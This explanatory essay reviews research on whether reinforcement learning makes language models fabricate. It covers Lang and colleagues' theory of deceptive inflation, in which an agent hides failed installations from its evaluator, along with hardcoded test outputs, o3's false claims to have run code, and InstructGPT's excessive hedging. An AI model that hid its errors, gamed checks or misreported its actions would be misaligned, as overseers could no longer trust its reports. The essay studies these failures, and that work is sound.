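The warning from Evans and colleagues comes closest of those from 2021 to meeting the five tests. It has a mechanism, applies to language models and concerns false statements of fact. It falls short on direction, because they argued that the problem would persist as models grew, which could be true even if the rate fell. They also thought the same method might teach models to be truthful if people carefully judged statements against clear criteria and marked down the false ones. So they were warning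 about careless feedback, not claiming that reinforcement learning would cause fabrication whatever the reward.

A footnote in the same paper discusses why GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model from 2020, did not learn to say "I don't know" when it lacked an answer. Evans and colleagues attributed this to imitation, because the people who wrote its training text knew different things from the model and so admitted ignorance on different questions. They did not connect the failure to reinforcement learning, where a reward that gives nothing for abstaining has the same effect.

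### References as a remedy

OpenAI built something close to the careful feedback that Evans and colleagues had in mind. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to search the web and answer questions with references. They collected about 21,500 comparisons in which people chose between two answers, each with supporting passages that let them judge accuracy "without engaging in a difficult and subjective process of independent research".

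The model could not invent a source, because to add a reference it had to issue a command quoting a passage from the page it was on, and the software recorded the passage only if it found the text there. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the best model's answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time. It beat GPT-3 on both measures but fell short of people. This counts against any simple claim that optimising for approval makes a model less truthful. It is weak evidence about the reward itself, though, because the model could also look things up and had learned from human demonstrations. The best version also did not use reinforcement learning, but instead wrote 64 answers and kept the one that the reward model ranked highest.

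References help the rater, but the rater sees only the passages the model quoted, so a one-sided selection can look just like a fair one.

### A theory of the rater who sees only part

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024), from the University of Amsterdam and UC Berkeley, modeled this gap mathematically. It studied RLHF under partial observability, where the AI system sees everything relevant to the task and the human evaluator sees only some of it. The paper pointed out that when ChatGPT browsed the web, users were already rating its answers without seeing the pages it had read, and that OpenAI's privacy policy allowed the company to train on those ratings.

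In their model, the true value of what the system does is its total reward by the evaluator's own standards. The evaluator sees only a record, such as a log file, and has to infer what happened. If several histories could have produced the same log, the evaluator gives each a probability and judges the log by the weighted average of their values, called the apparent value. The evaluator usually prefers the log with the higher apparent value.

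Standard RLHF treats an evaluator's preferences as if the evaluator had seen everything, so it learns how good the system's behaviour looks to the evaluator and trains the system to maximise that.

Lang and colleagues define the overestimation error as the amount by which the apparent value exceeds the true value, or zero if it does not. They define the underestimation error the same way in the other direction. A way of acting shows *deceptive inflation* relative to a reference if its average overestimation error and its apparent value are both higher, which means it looks better partly because the evaluator overrates it more.

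### How hiding a failed command pays

The paper's main example is an agent that sets up a computer. It first installs the drivers for an Nvidia graphics chip and then tries to install CUDA, software for running calculations on the chip. The drivers are worth 1 point. A working CUDA adds 10 points, and a failed attempt subtracts 5. Hiding the failure subtracts 1 more because the evaluator would rather know about it.

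The agent can hide a failed CUDA installation by adding a short instruction to the command to discard any error messages. If the installation succeeds, the success appears in the log as usual. If it fails, only the drivers appear in the log, just as if the agent had never tried to install CUDA. Suppose the installation works half the time, and an evaluator who sees only the drivers in the log thinks it equally likely that the installation failed or that the agent never tried it.

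A failure that appears in the log is worth 1 − 5 = −4 points, and the evaluator scores it correctly. A hidden failure is worth −5, but the evaluator thinks there is an even chance that the agent stopped after the drivers, which would be worth 1, so the apparent value is (1 − 5)/2 = −2. Hiding the failure therefore makes the outcome look two points better even though it is one point worse. Averaging over successes and failures gives the following values.

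| After installing the drivers, the agent | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| stops | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| tries CUDA and hides any error | 3.0 | 4.5 |

RLHF selects the agent that hides its errors, even though the agent that logs them would serve the evaluator best. In this case of deceptive inflation, the evaluator overrates the agent that hides its errors by 1.5 points on average but does not overrate the honest one.

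A more suspicious evaluator would remove the incentive. If *s* is the probability the evaluator gives to a hidden failure, the log that mentions only the drivers has an apparent value of 1 − 6*s*. Hiding pays as long as this is above the −4 for an open failure, which means

*s* < 5/6.

Honesty would earn a higher reward only if the evaluator were more than 83% sure of a cover-up. When Lang and colleagues trained simulated agents on a simulated evaluator's choices, the agents switched to honest logging exactly where the theory predicted.

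A suspicious evaluator causes a different problem. Suppose the installation works only one time in ten, so the agent should stop after installing the drivers. An evaluator who is 90% sure that silence means a cover-up values stopping at −4.4 points and an openly logged attempt at −2.5. RLHF then selects the attempt, even though it will probably fail, because the log shows that the agent is hiding nothing. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*, meaning that the agent gives up true value to stop the evaluator from underrating it.

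They prove that, under three conditions, the behaviour RLHF prefers must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The conditions are that the same events always produce the same record, that the preferred behaviour is not truly the best, and that RLHF would not also accept the truly best behaviour as optimal.

The reason is simple bookkeeping, since

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation.

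The behaviour the evaluator prefers appears more valuable than the best behaviour but is actually less valuable. This can happen only if the evaluator overestimates it more, or underestimates it less, than the best behaviour. Deceptive inflation is greater overestimation combined with a higher apparent value, and overjustification is less underestimation combined with a lower true value.

The theorem is general, but it describes only the end point of training with unlimited comparisons. It doesn't show how often a real model would deceive anyone, how long training takes to reach that end point, or whether deception rises steadily along the way.

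### Credit for work that never happened

A second example in the paper is closer to o3's imaginary laptop. The agent installs the programming language Python and may then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. This time the log shows a message if the NumPy installation fails but not if it succeeds, so the lack of a message can mean that the installation worked or that the agent never tried. The evaluator optimistically thinks there is a 90% chance that it worked.

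If an attempt succeeds half the time, an honest attempt is worth 3 points but appears to be worth 2.75. Doing nothing is worth 1 point but appears to be worth 5.5, because the evaluator gives the agent 90% of the credit for an installation it skipped. RLHF therefore selects the agent that does nothing. The agent could instead print a long confirmation of each success, which the evaluator finds a nuisance, but this would appear to be worth only 2.5 points. Doing nothing appears better than printing confirmations whenever the evaluator thinks silence is more than 30% likely to mean success.

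In both examples the agent misleads by leaving something out. o3, by contrast, stated that it had run code, and Lang and colleagues excluded such statements from their analysis. In their model, what the evaluator sees depends on the state of the computer, not on what the agent says about it. They did mention a case they called more speculative, in which AI models might one day influence people's observations by "telling us the outcomes of their actions". They imagined a system that manages your savings and assures you that they are growing when they are not.

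That sentence closely anticipates false reports about a model's own actions, but it is an aside about a problem the paper deliberately leaves out. A small extension of the NumPy example shows how much the problem matters. Suppose the evaluator is sceptical and gives silence only a 20% chance of meaning success. Doing nothing now looks worth 2 points, less than the 2.5 for a real attempt with a long confirmation, so the agent does the work. But if the agent can write "NumPy is installed" and the evaluator believes this with 80% confidence, doing nothing looks worth 5 points, and the benefit of the evaluator's scepticism is lost.

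Lang and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by changing the training method to account for what the simulated evaluator could see. This produced the best behaviour in three of four test cases, but in the example with the even odds the agent still hid its CUDA failures. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was set to discard errors, so even with better modelling of the evaluator, the training method cannot infer from the evaluator's choices which of the two they would prefer.

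The theory's revised version, from autumn 2024, cites some empirical work, namely OpenAI's system card for o1 and the first experiment to measure, with human evaluators, whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing. The theory's own tests did not involve language models or real people.

### Can an automatic check be fooled?

The warnings about raters all depend on a person forming a false belief, which an automatic check cannot do. Kenton and colleagues noted this advantage in 2021, writing that in question answering, comparison with the correct answer can detect a wrong one, and that games such as chess have a simple win-or-loss signal that a programmer can specify correctly. Someone who accepted all these warnings could reasonably have concluded that developers should reward correctness instead of approval wherever they can.

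That conclusion holds for the final answer, but a check that looks only at the result also sees only part of what the model did. Lang and colleagues state their theorem for human evaluators, but the arithmetic behind it applies to any score that can differ from the true value. Suppose a user values a correct answer at 1 point and would deduct half a point for a false account of how the model reached it. A check that looks only at the answer gives 1 point either way, so it overrates the answer with the false account by half a point.

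Hiding the CUDA failure raised the agent's score, but a model that falsely adds "I ran the code" to a correct answer is neither rewarded nor penalised for it. The theory alone therefore does not predict that such false statements will become more common. An increase would need another cause, such as the shortcut that Chen and colleagues' medical model seems to have found.

Sometimes an automatic check does reward pretence. If a programming task has ten tests, a model can write a program that contains only the ten expected outputs. The program gets full marks but fails on an eleventh input. This is deceptive inflation in the full sense, because the check overrates the program and scores it higher than an honest but imperfect attempt. As with the robot hand, the result looks successful only because the observer's view is limited.

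Kenton and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment in which an agent learned to deceive without any human rater. Lewis and colleagues trained the agent to negotiate by playing against versions of itself and rewarded it for negotiating successfully. The experiment supports the general worry about rewarding outcomes, but it is a poor model of mathematics or coding. A negotiator has to influence the other side to get a good deal, so misleading statements can directly improve the result.

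The early warnings therefore apply only partly to correctness-based training. They share the insight that a reward covers only what the evaluator can see, which is true of any evaluator. But the mechanism they usually describe, in which the model gains by being persuasive, is absent when the score doesn't depend on persuasion. In both cases, the natural remedy is to let the evaluator see more, as OpenAI did with white lines and later with references. Supervising the individual steps of a model's reasoning is another way to do this.

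When a chatbot falsely reports an action, such as running code on its laptop, a human rater may believe the claim and reward the answer, or find it absurd and mark the answer down. A check that compares only the final number is unaffected by the claim, so replacing the rater with such a check removes both the reward for a convincing lie and the penalty for an obvious one.

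## The expectation that reinforcement learning would reduce hallucination

Some researchers worried that human raters would reward convincing falsehoods, but others saw reinforcement learning as a remedy for hallucination. In April 2023, two years before o3, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman and language researcher Yoav Goldberg both argued that imitation teaches models to make things up and that reinforcement learning can correct this. If that was the common view, the field expected the opposite of what happened with o3. How strongly their argument suggests that researchers failed to anticipate the problem depends on what kind of reward they had in mind.

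### Imitating someone who knows more

The AI researcher Leo Gao had made the central point in December 2021, in a post called *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*. Behaviour cloning means imitation, and a model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. The person who writes an example answer often has knowledge the model lacks, so the model learns to copy the person's confidence without the knowledge behind it.

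Suppose a delivery company trains a model on its clerks' replies to customers who ask when a parcel will arrive. The clerks look up each parcel on a screen that the model cannot see. They tell 40% of customers Monday, 35% Tuesday and 25% Wednesday, and they are always right. A perfect imitator names the same days in the same proportions and with the same assurance, but it has no tracking information, so its chance of being right is

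0.4² + 0.35² + 0.25² = 0.345,

or about one in three. It never offers to check, because the clerks never said they needed to.

Gao put this in general terms. If *x* is what the person does and *h* is the information that only the person has, imitation trains the model to match

P(*x*) = Σ P(*x* | *h*) P(*h*),

where the sum runs over every possible *h*. Drawing from this distribution is equivalent to making up a value for *h* and then acting as though it were known. Gao was especially worried that the failure is silent, since nothing in the model's reply shows that it guessed. Better imitation doesn't help either, because the imitator in the example is already perfect. Gao therefore expected the problem to persist even in models more capable than people.

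The problem can also arise when the person has no information that the model lacks. Gao imagined a person and a model doing sums, with a small penalty for using a calculator. If a correct answer earns 1 point and the penalty is 0.1, a person who gets 95% of sums right unaided should ignore the calculator, because they average 0.95 points without it and 0.9 with it. A model that gets only 60% right unaided should always use it, but if it imitates the person it never will, and it averages 0.6 points instead of 0.9.

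Gao argued that reinforcement learning would correct a model's underuse of a calculator, because the model would get more reward whenever it happened to use the calculator and so would learn to use it more. Gao concluded more generally that reinforcement learning gives an agent an incentive to become calibrated, because overconfidence and underconfidence both reduce its reward.

But Gao did not predict that hallucination would fall. Gao warned that a model can exploit any reward simple enough to write down or learn, and that the effects are harder to foresee than those of imitation. A model trained by imitation and then by reinforcement learning might have the problems of "either, both, or neither". Developers usually penalise the model for moving far from the imitation model it started as, which limits reward hacking but also makes the habit of guessing harder to unlearn. Gao hoped for a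 penalty that would be small for changes in calibration and large for other changes, and doubted that adjusting the size of the usual penalty would be enough.

In the calculator example, the alternative to guessing leads to a correct answer, so a reward for correctness is enough to encourage it. This is not true in later versions of the argument. When a model has no calculator, search engine or other way to find out, the alternative is to say "I don't know", which earns a reward only if the developer chooses to give one.

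### The name of the Han Solo film

Schulman applied the argument to chatbots in a Berkeley talk, "RL and Truthfulness", which the AI news site The Decoder summarised. He described a pretrained model as containing a web of facts from its training text. In his view, imitation then teaches the model how to use those facts in its answers and adds few new ones.

If a training example asks "What is the genre of Star Wars?" and gives the answer "Sci-Fi", the model has probably already learned this fact, and the example trains it to answer from what it has learned. Another example might ask for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, which is *Solo*. If the model hasn't learned about that film, the example trains it to make up a name, even though the answer given is correct. Wrong answers can have the opposite effect, training the model to withhold facts it has learned.

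The people who write the examples cannot avoid this just by being careful, because they do not know which facts the model has learned. Schulman predicted that small models trained to imitate ChatGPT, a popular practice at the time, would hallucinate more. A small model has learned fewer facts than ChatGPT, so it would be trained to answer questions that only the larger model had the facts to answer.

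Schulman proposed a two-stage remedy. He thought that models can estimate whether they know the answer, at least for simple questions. Imitation could therefore teach a model the phrases for expressing doubt, challenging a false premise or admitting a mistake. Reinforcement learning would then teach the model when to use them, by rewarding it according to the results of its own answers.

Schulman did not think OpenAI had solved the problem, and he described several obstacles. Long answers usually mix true and false statements, which makes them hard to score. Raters may lack the information to verify a claim. RLHF also depends on human approval, or as Schulman put it, on "what's convincing, what sounds right". Kenton, Evans and their colleagues had raised the same concern in 2021. In another 2023 talk, *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback*, Schulman described RLHF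 as a chain of approximations, each of which can widen the gap between the desired result and the actual one.

### Goldberg's stronger version

Goldberg wrote *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023) after wondering why developers used reinforcement learning when it is harder and more expensive than supervised training. The essay credits Schulman with the main argument but states it with far fewer reservations. Goldberg argued that developers *must* use reinforcement learning for questions that a model has to answer from its own knowledge, because supervised training "teaches the model to lie".

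According to the essay, the effect of imitation depends on whether the model knows the answer in a training example. If it does, imitation strengthens the link between the question and what the model knows, which is what the developer wants. If it does not, the model may memorise that one answer, which is harmless but useless for other questions. Or it may learn something general, and the only general lesson available is to produce a plausible answer without knowing it. A model that generalises better from such examples therefore makes up more.

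In reinforcement learning, some of the model's invented answers will be right by luck, so it may at first learn to invent more. But Goldberg argued that most invented answers are wrong and get bad scores, so in the long run the model will learn to rely on its own knowledge, "or abstain".

Several readers objected that imitation can change all of a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. They argued that the model would then learn that the film is called *Solo*, as it would have in pretraining, without being taught to lie. Another commenter replied that training a model on the populations of some countries teaches it to answer population questions with a number, without teaching it the populations of other countries. This reply fits Goldberg's argument, which grants that the model may memorise the examples and concerns how it answers other questions.

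The expectation soon appeared in the research literature. *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (2023), a survey of hallucination, describes reinforcement learning as a way for models to explore the limits of their knowledge and decline questions beyond them instead of fabricating answers. The main problem it identifies is too much caution. In one example, ChatGPT hedged instead of giving the clear answer it gave elsewhere in the conversation. The survey suggests that a badly designed reward or poor training data might be responsible.

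### What "or abstain" requires

Goldberg's argument that bad scores will discourage invention holds only if the model has an alternative that scores better. A model that doesn't know the answer can't reliably give it, so the alternative has to be abstention. Goldberg discussed abstention in what the essay labelled a "smaller remark", but it turned out to be more important than that label suggests.

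The remark proposes a very high score for a correct answer, a medium-low score for abstaining and a strong negative score for an error. If a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns *a* and an error costs *c*, a model with probability *p* of being right does better by answering when

*p* > (*a* + *c*) / (1 + *c*).

With a score of *a* = 0.2 for abstaining and a penalty of *c* = 1 for an error, the model should answer when it is more than 60% sure. If an abstention scores the same as an error (*a* = −1), the threshold falls to zero. Invented answers still get bad scores, as Goldberg said, but no worse than abstentions do.

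Goldberg warned that this reward is "not easy to get right", and the formula shows one reason. If *a* rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the threshold rises from 60% to 90%, and the model withholds many answers that would probably have been correct. Goldberg called this risk of too many abstentions an open research question. Reinforcement learning also can only reward what the model writes, so a reward for abstention has no effect if the model never writes "I don't know". Goldberg therefore suggested first teaching it to abstain through imitation. The later experiments with a three-valued reward, which sharply reduced wrong answers, support the remark.

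The essay's final proposal comes close to dropping the condition. Human scoring was slow and expensive, so Goldberg suggested that a second model judge whether each answer means the same as one written by a person. This is an early description of a correctness-based reward for language models. But unless the developer adds a rule for abstentions, this comparison scores "I don't know" as a mismatch with "*Solo*", just like a wrong film title. Goldberg had stated the need for such a rule earlier in the essay but did not repeat it here, or warn that a reward without it would encourage models to make up answers.

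The argument therefore predicts that reinforcement learning will reduce hallucination when errors are penalized more heavily than abstentions, and it implies a problem when they are not. Neither Goldberg nor Schulman, in The Decoder's report of his talk, drew the second conclusion. Someone who read them in 2023 would have thought that reinforcement learning was the way to reduce hallucination and that it would probably make models too cautious.

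### What a ranking can teach

OpenAI was using a reward based on raters' rankings of answers, which was less closely tied to truth than Goldberg's. Schulman pointed out that a ranking shows which of two answers is better but not by how much, so it is a poor signal for teaching a model exactly when to express doubt.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained InstructGPT's reward model so that the difference between two answers' rewards equals the log odds that a rater prefers one to the other. If raters prefer a correct answer to an abstention 90% of the time, the correct answer scores ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2 points, more than the abstention. The difference reflects how consistently raters agree, regardless of whether the error is a wrong birthday or a wrong dose of medicine.

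Suppose raters can check every claim and prefer an abstention to a wrong answer 90% of the time. A wrong answer then scores 2.2 points below an abstention, and the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. If raters can rarely check claims, they may prefer the abstention only 60% of the time. A wrong answer then scores 0.4 points below an abstention, and the threshold falls to about 16%. If raters prefer the confident wrong answer more than half the time, guessing gives the model a higher expected score than abstaining, however unsure it is.

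So the same procedure can encourage honesty or guessing, depending on how often raters notice mistakes. RLHF as practised in 2023 was at best a partial version of the remedy.

### What InstructGPT's results showed

OpenAI already had relevant data from InstructGPT when Schulman spoke, and he had co-written the InstructGPT paper. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the OpenAI post that announced InstructGPT, reported that the new models made up facts less often than GPT-3. The post's figures also include a version of GPT-3 trained only by imitation, and they combine results from models of three sizes, from 1.3 billion to 175 billion parameters.

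| Measure | GPT-3 | Imitation only | InstructGPT (RLHF) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination on customers' prompts (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |

GPT-3 had a hallucination rate of 41%. InstructGPT's rate was less than half that, but the version trained only by imitation hallucinated less than half as often as InstructGPT. The paper gives the same rate for GPT-3 but a somewhat higher one, 21%, for InstructGPT.

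A commenter on Goldberg's essay pointed out this discrepancy within days. The commenter was puzzled by the "new narrative" that imitation causes hallucination and RLHF reduces it, and said the arguments for it would remain unconvincing until someone explained the discrepancy. Another commenter replied that the paper's chart combines the three model sizes, and that imitation did better on hallucination only at the largest size, by a small margin.

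That reply is hard to reconcile with the combined figures in OpenAI's post. If the whole gap of 9.4 percentage points came from one model size, the gap at that size would be at least 9.4 points, and about 28 if each size supplied a third of the answers. Even if the reply were correct, it would offer little reassurance, because the largest model was the most capable of the three. The results for each size are, however, based on few answers, which is why Ouyang and colleagues combined them.

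A better defence of Schulman and Goldberg is that the hallucination figures don't measure whether a model can judge what it remembers. They come from closed-domain tasks, such as summarising an article, where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text and anything the model added counted as hallucination. Goldberg had distinguished these tasks from questions that rely on the model's own knowledge, and said that imitation works very well for the closed-domain tasks, so the essay would lead us to expect a low hallucination rate after imitation.

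TruthfulQA comes closer because the model answers from memory, and RLHF did twice as well as imitation on it. Ouyang and colleagues also tried telling the models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were certain. The RLHF models then tended to give truthful but uninformative replies rather than confident falsehoods, and GPT-3 was worse at this. But a model that repeats one of TruthfulQA's misconceptions, such as a myth about coughing and heart attacks, has usually learned it from its training text, which is a different failure from inventing the title of a film. Neither measure directly tests whether RLHF stops a model from inventing facts.

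The table also does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning on hallucination. The 7.8% rate is for the imitation-only model, which went through its training examples 16 times. The 17.2% rate is for InstructGPT, which started reinforcement learning from a different model that had gone through them only twice, with some ordinary pretraining text mixed in. Ouyang and colleagues do not give that model's hallucination rate, so reinforcement learning may have raised it, lowered it or left it unchanged.

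OpenAI's instructions to raters are one reason to suspect that hallucination rose. When raters compared answers for training, OpenAI asked them to put helpfulness to the user first. For the final evaluation, it asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because it cared most about those. The reward therefore gave truthfulness less weight than the evaluation did. An answer that added a useful-sounding detail to a summary could be rewarded in training but marked down in the evaluation.

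The raters were also told to reward humility, and the paper suggests that this may have made InstructGPT hedge too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model answered that there was no way to predict it accurately, although according to the paper the pumpkin would probably disintegrate.

Another example shows that a model can hedge and fabricate in the same answer. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model replied that there was no clear answer, then attributed to "some experts" the belief that a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. It described other theories, then added that no hard scientific evidence supported any of them. The model had learned cautious phrases, as Schulman's first stage intended, but had not learned when to abstain. These questions were chosen to illustrate mistakes, so they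 are not typical, but they show why rewarding a model for sounding modest is a poor substitute for rewarding it for abstaining.

### Calibration before and after training

OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report challenged Gao's claim about calibration more directly in March 2023, a month before the Berkeley talk. It compared the model's performance on multiple-choice exam questions before and after its later training, which included RLHF. Before that training, the probability the model gave to an answer closely matched how often such answers were right, but the match was much worse afterwards.

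This concerns a different kind of calibration from the one Gao had in mind, though it looks like the opposite of what Gao expected. Suppose a model estimates that option A has a 60% chance of being correct and option B 40%. If it chooses A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, its output probabilities are perfectly calibrated, and it is right 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52). If it always chooses A, it is right 60% of the time. A reward for correct answers therefore pushes the model towards always choosing A, and its output probability for A rises towards 100% even though it estimates only a 60% chance that A is correct.

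The model may still have the information that A is only 60% likely, and may still use it to decide whether to consult a calculator. Gao's argument is about decisions like this, where misplaced confidence reduces reward, so the GPT-4 result does not refute it. The comparison also cannot separate the effects of imitation and RLHF, because the later training combined them. The result did show that later training could damage one useful sign of whether a model was guessing. By the spring of 2023, there was therefore reason to doubt that "reinforcement learning rewards calibration" held as a general rule.

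### When better examples made a model worse

In May 2024, Lin, Luyu Gao and colleagues published a more careful test, *FLAME*, which found that both stages of the usual training could increase false claims. They began by training a small version of Llama 2, Meta's open model, only to write short biographies, with 500 people as subjects for training and 183 others for testing. An automatic tool called FActScore split each biography into separate claims and measured the percentage that were correct.

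To produce better training examples, the researchers let the original model look up documents while it wrote. Its biographies improved from 39.1% correct to 55.4%. The researchers then used several methods to train copies of the model, which had to write without documents.

| Training | Share of claims correct | Correct claims per biography | False claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.1% | 14.4 | 22.0 |
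| Imitating its own biographies | 37.9% | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Imitating the biographies written with documents | 35.7% | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| Preferring its own more accurate biographies to its less accurate ones | 41.6% | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| Preferring biographies written with documents to its own | 23.5% | 12.7 | 34.9 |

The imitation results support Schulman's point about the Han Solo film. The biographies written with documents were more accurate than the model's own, but the model was slightly less accurate, by about two percentage points, after imitating them than after imitating its own. This is probably because they contained facts the model did not know.

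The effect in the last row is much larger. Lin and colleagues replaced reinforcement learning with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. In every pair, the preferred biography was written in the more reliable way, but the trained model made over 50% more false claims than the original. It seems to have learned the style of someone writing with documents to hand.

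Goldberg's argument depended on the model receiving scores for its own answers, but the preferred answers in the last row contained information from elsewhere. The result therefore doesn't contradict Goldberg, even though the model had examples of what not to write as well as what to write. When both answers in each pair came from the model itself, its accuracy rose above its starting level. Training on preferences can therefore carry the same danger that Gao and Schulman saw in imitation, and using the model's own answers avoids it.

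Lin and colleagues also traced hallucination in general assistants to the standard reward, which favours helpful answers to many kinds of request, often longer and more detailed ones. Suppose a model writes the ten claims it is surest of and gets eight right. If it adds ten more and gets five of them right, the answer has thirteen correct claims and seven false ones, up from eight and two. A judge who values detail and does not check each claim will prefer the longer answer.

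Their remedy, tested on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, trained the model differently on requests for facts. For those requests, the model imitated answers drawn from its own knowledge instead of answers written by people. It then trained on extra pairs of its own answers, ranked by a second reward that checked each claim against retrieved documents. This raised the FActScore on biographies by 5.6 points over the standard method. On general requests, a judge model still preferred its answers to the standard method's slightly more than half the time.

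The paper came out eleven months before o3 and described an increase in false claims, which none of the optimists had predicted. Its account of longer answers also resembles OpenAI's explanation that o3 made more claims overall. But Lin and colleagues were writing about a reward for helpfulness, which directly encourages extra detail, unlike a reward for one correct final answer. Their explanation would therefore cover o3 only if OpenAI also trained it with a helpfulness reward, or if it had learned to add detail some other way.

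## DeepMind's 2022 comparison of rewarding answers and rewarding reasoning steps

Most of the warnings and hopes from 2017 to 2023 concerned rewards that depend on human judgement, but in November 2022 DeepMind published an experiment on rewards based on correctness. Uesato and colleagues trained a language model on mathematics problems in several ways and had people check its reasoning step by step to see whether a model that learns only from final answers also learns to reason correctly.

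### Training on answers and training on steps

Every version started from the same pretrained 70-billion-parameter model. The problems came from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. All the answers are whole numbers, so a program can mark them. The researchers used 7,118 problems for training and 1,319 for testing.

Their simplest process-based method was imitation, which trained the model to reproduce the worked solutions that people had written for GSM8K. Their outcome-based method was expert iteration, a simple form of reinforcement learning. With five worked examples in its prompt, the model wrote 96 solutions to each training problem. A program kept the solutions with the right final answer, and the researchers trained the model to imitate them. They ran this cycle five times, using the improved model to write each new set of solutions. Nothing in the cycle checks the reasoning,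 so a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning stays in the training set. In another version, the model imitated the human solutions before going through expert iteration.

The researchers also trained two reward models to score solutions one step at a time. The outcome reward model learned to predict, after each step, whether the solution would end in the right answer, so it needed no human judgements of the reasoning. The step reward model learned from 1,560 of the model's solutions in which people had marked the first major mistake, if any. A reward model could select the solutions used for training, or choose the best of 96 attempts at a test problem. Without one, the system gave the most common answer among its attempts.

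### Counting false steps behind right answers

Suppose an adult's train ticket costs £12 and a child's costs half as much, and a problem asks what one adult and two children pay. A model generates a solution stating that the adult pays £12, the booking fee is £12 and the total is therefore £24. The total is right, but the problem mentions no booking fee, and the solution omits the children's fares. An automatic check of the total would accept this solution, while a person reading it would mark the second step as false.

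Trace error is the share of solutions with a correct final answer that contain at least one false step. If people find such a step in 10 of 200 correct solutions, the trace error is 5%. Uesato and colleagues reported it separately because wrong answers are easy to filter out, whereas a false step in a solution with a correct answer may reach a student trying to learn the method.

Trace error covers more than fabrication. In a real example, which the researchers chose because it was bad, the model had to work out how many face masks a man uses in two days. It got the right answer, 12, after writing that there are "2 days in a day". That sentence is garbled rather than fabricated, but it counts toward trace error as much as the booking fee does.

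### Similar answers, different reasoning

For each of ten versions of the system, two raters checked the solutions to 200 correctly answered problems. The table gives their average judgements for the main versions. The lower figure in brackets counts a solution as faulty only if both raters judged it faulty, and the higher figure counts it if either did.

| Training | Method of choosing a solution | Final-answer error | Trace error |
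|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples in the prompt, no further training | Vote | 41.5% | Not measured |
| Prompt, then training on answers | Vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| Prompt, then training on answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| Prompt, then training with the outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) |
| Imitation | Vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
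| Imitation, then training on answers | Vote | 20.2% | 12.1% (4.6–19.6) |
| Imitation | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
| Imitation, then training on answers | Outcome reward model | 14.2% | 3.7% (0.5–6.9) |
| Imitation, then training with the step reward model | Step reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) |

Training only on answers gave a final-answer error of 23.5%, close to the 22.3% from imitation, and it needed only a number for each problem instead of a full worked solution. But its trace error was 19.8%, compared with 11.4% for imitation.

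Uesato and colleagues summarised their findings by comparing a trace error of 12.4%, which they called the best result from training directly on final answers, with 3.8% for their best process-based method. However, their table shows that 12.4% is the best result only for models that started from the prompt. A model that imitated human solutions before training on answers got 3.7% when the outcome reward model chose its solutions. Training on answers is therefore compatible with sound reasoning if the model starts from good examples and its output is screened.

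Using the outcome reward model during training reduced the trace error to 5.5%, even though that model had learned only from final answers. Its scores agreed with human judgements of each step 85% of the time, but only 77% of the time with the labels it had trained on, which recorded whether the final answer was right. The researchers suspected that spotting a bad step is easier for such a model than working out the answer internally. A reward based only on outcomes can thus provide a rough check on reasoning, though they cautioned that this might be specific to mathematics.

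The researchers also let the system abstain on the 30% of problems where the reward model was least confident. Final-answer error on the remaining problems fell about fivefold for the model trained by imitation but only threefold for the model trained on answers alone. The researchers thought doubtful answers might be easier for a reward model to detect when the correct ones are backed by sound reasoning. Because the reward model decided when to abstain, this result does not show whether training on answers makes a model less likely to say "I don't know".

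### Did training on answers add false steps?

The researchers would have needed to measure the trace error before and after training on answers to show that this training adds false steps. They did not measure it for the model that had only the five examples in its prompt, so the 19.8% after training could be higher or lower than before. It may have been lower, because the researchers said they threw away the solutions from earlier rounds for this version, as those contained many false steps that they didn't want the model to imitate.

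Training on answers raised the trace error of the model that began with imitation from 11.4% to 12.1%, or from about 23 faulty solutions to 24 on 200 problems. If we count only the faults that both raters saw, the rate fell slightly, from 4.8% to 4.6%. Trace error also fell, from 4.4% to 3.7%, when the outcome reward model chose the solutions. Uesato and colleagues acknowledged that the rise to 12.1% was not statistically significant, but they still cited it twice as support for the view that outcome-based training can produce right answers for wrong reasons.

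Trace error also leaves out solutions with a wrong answer, which contain a false step by definition because the answer is the last step. After the imitator was trained on answers, the share of its solutions with a wrong answer fell from 22.3% to 20.2%, while the share with a right answer but a false step rose from 8.9% to 9.7%. The total share of faulty solutions therefore fell slightly, from 31.2% to 29.9%.

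The experiment shows that rewarding answers can leave false steps in place. It gives no good evidence that such rewards add more of them.

### The safety argument behind the experiment

Part of the motivation came from Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, an April 2022 post by Stuhlmüller and Byun. Ought was building Elicit, an AI research assistant, and Stuhlmüller and Byun argued for breaking tasks into steps that people understand and supervising each one. They compared this approach to the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its parts and deployment plan, even though they had not seen many similar telescopes succeed.

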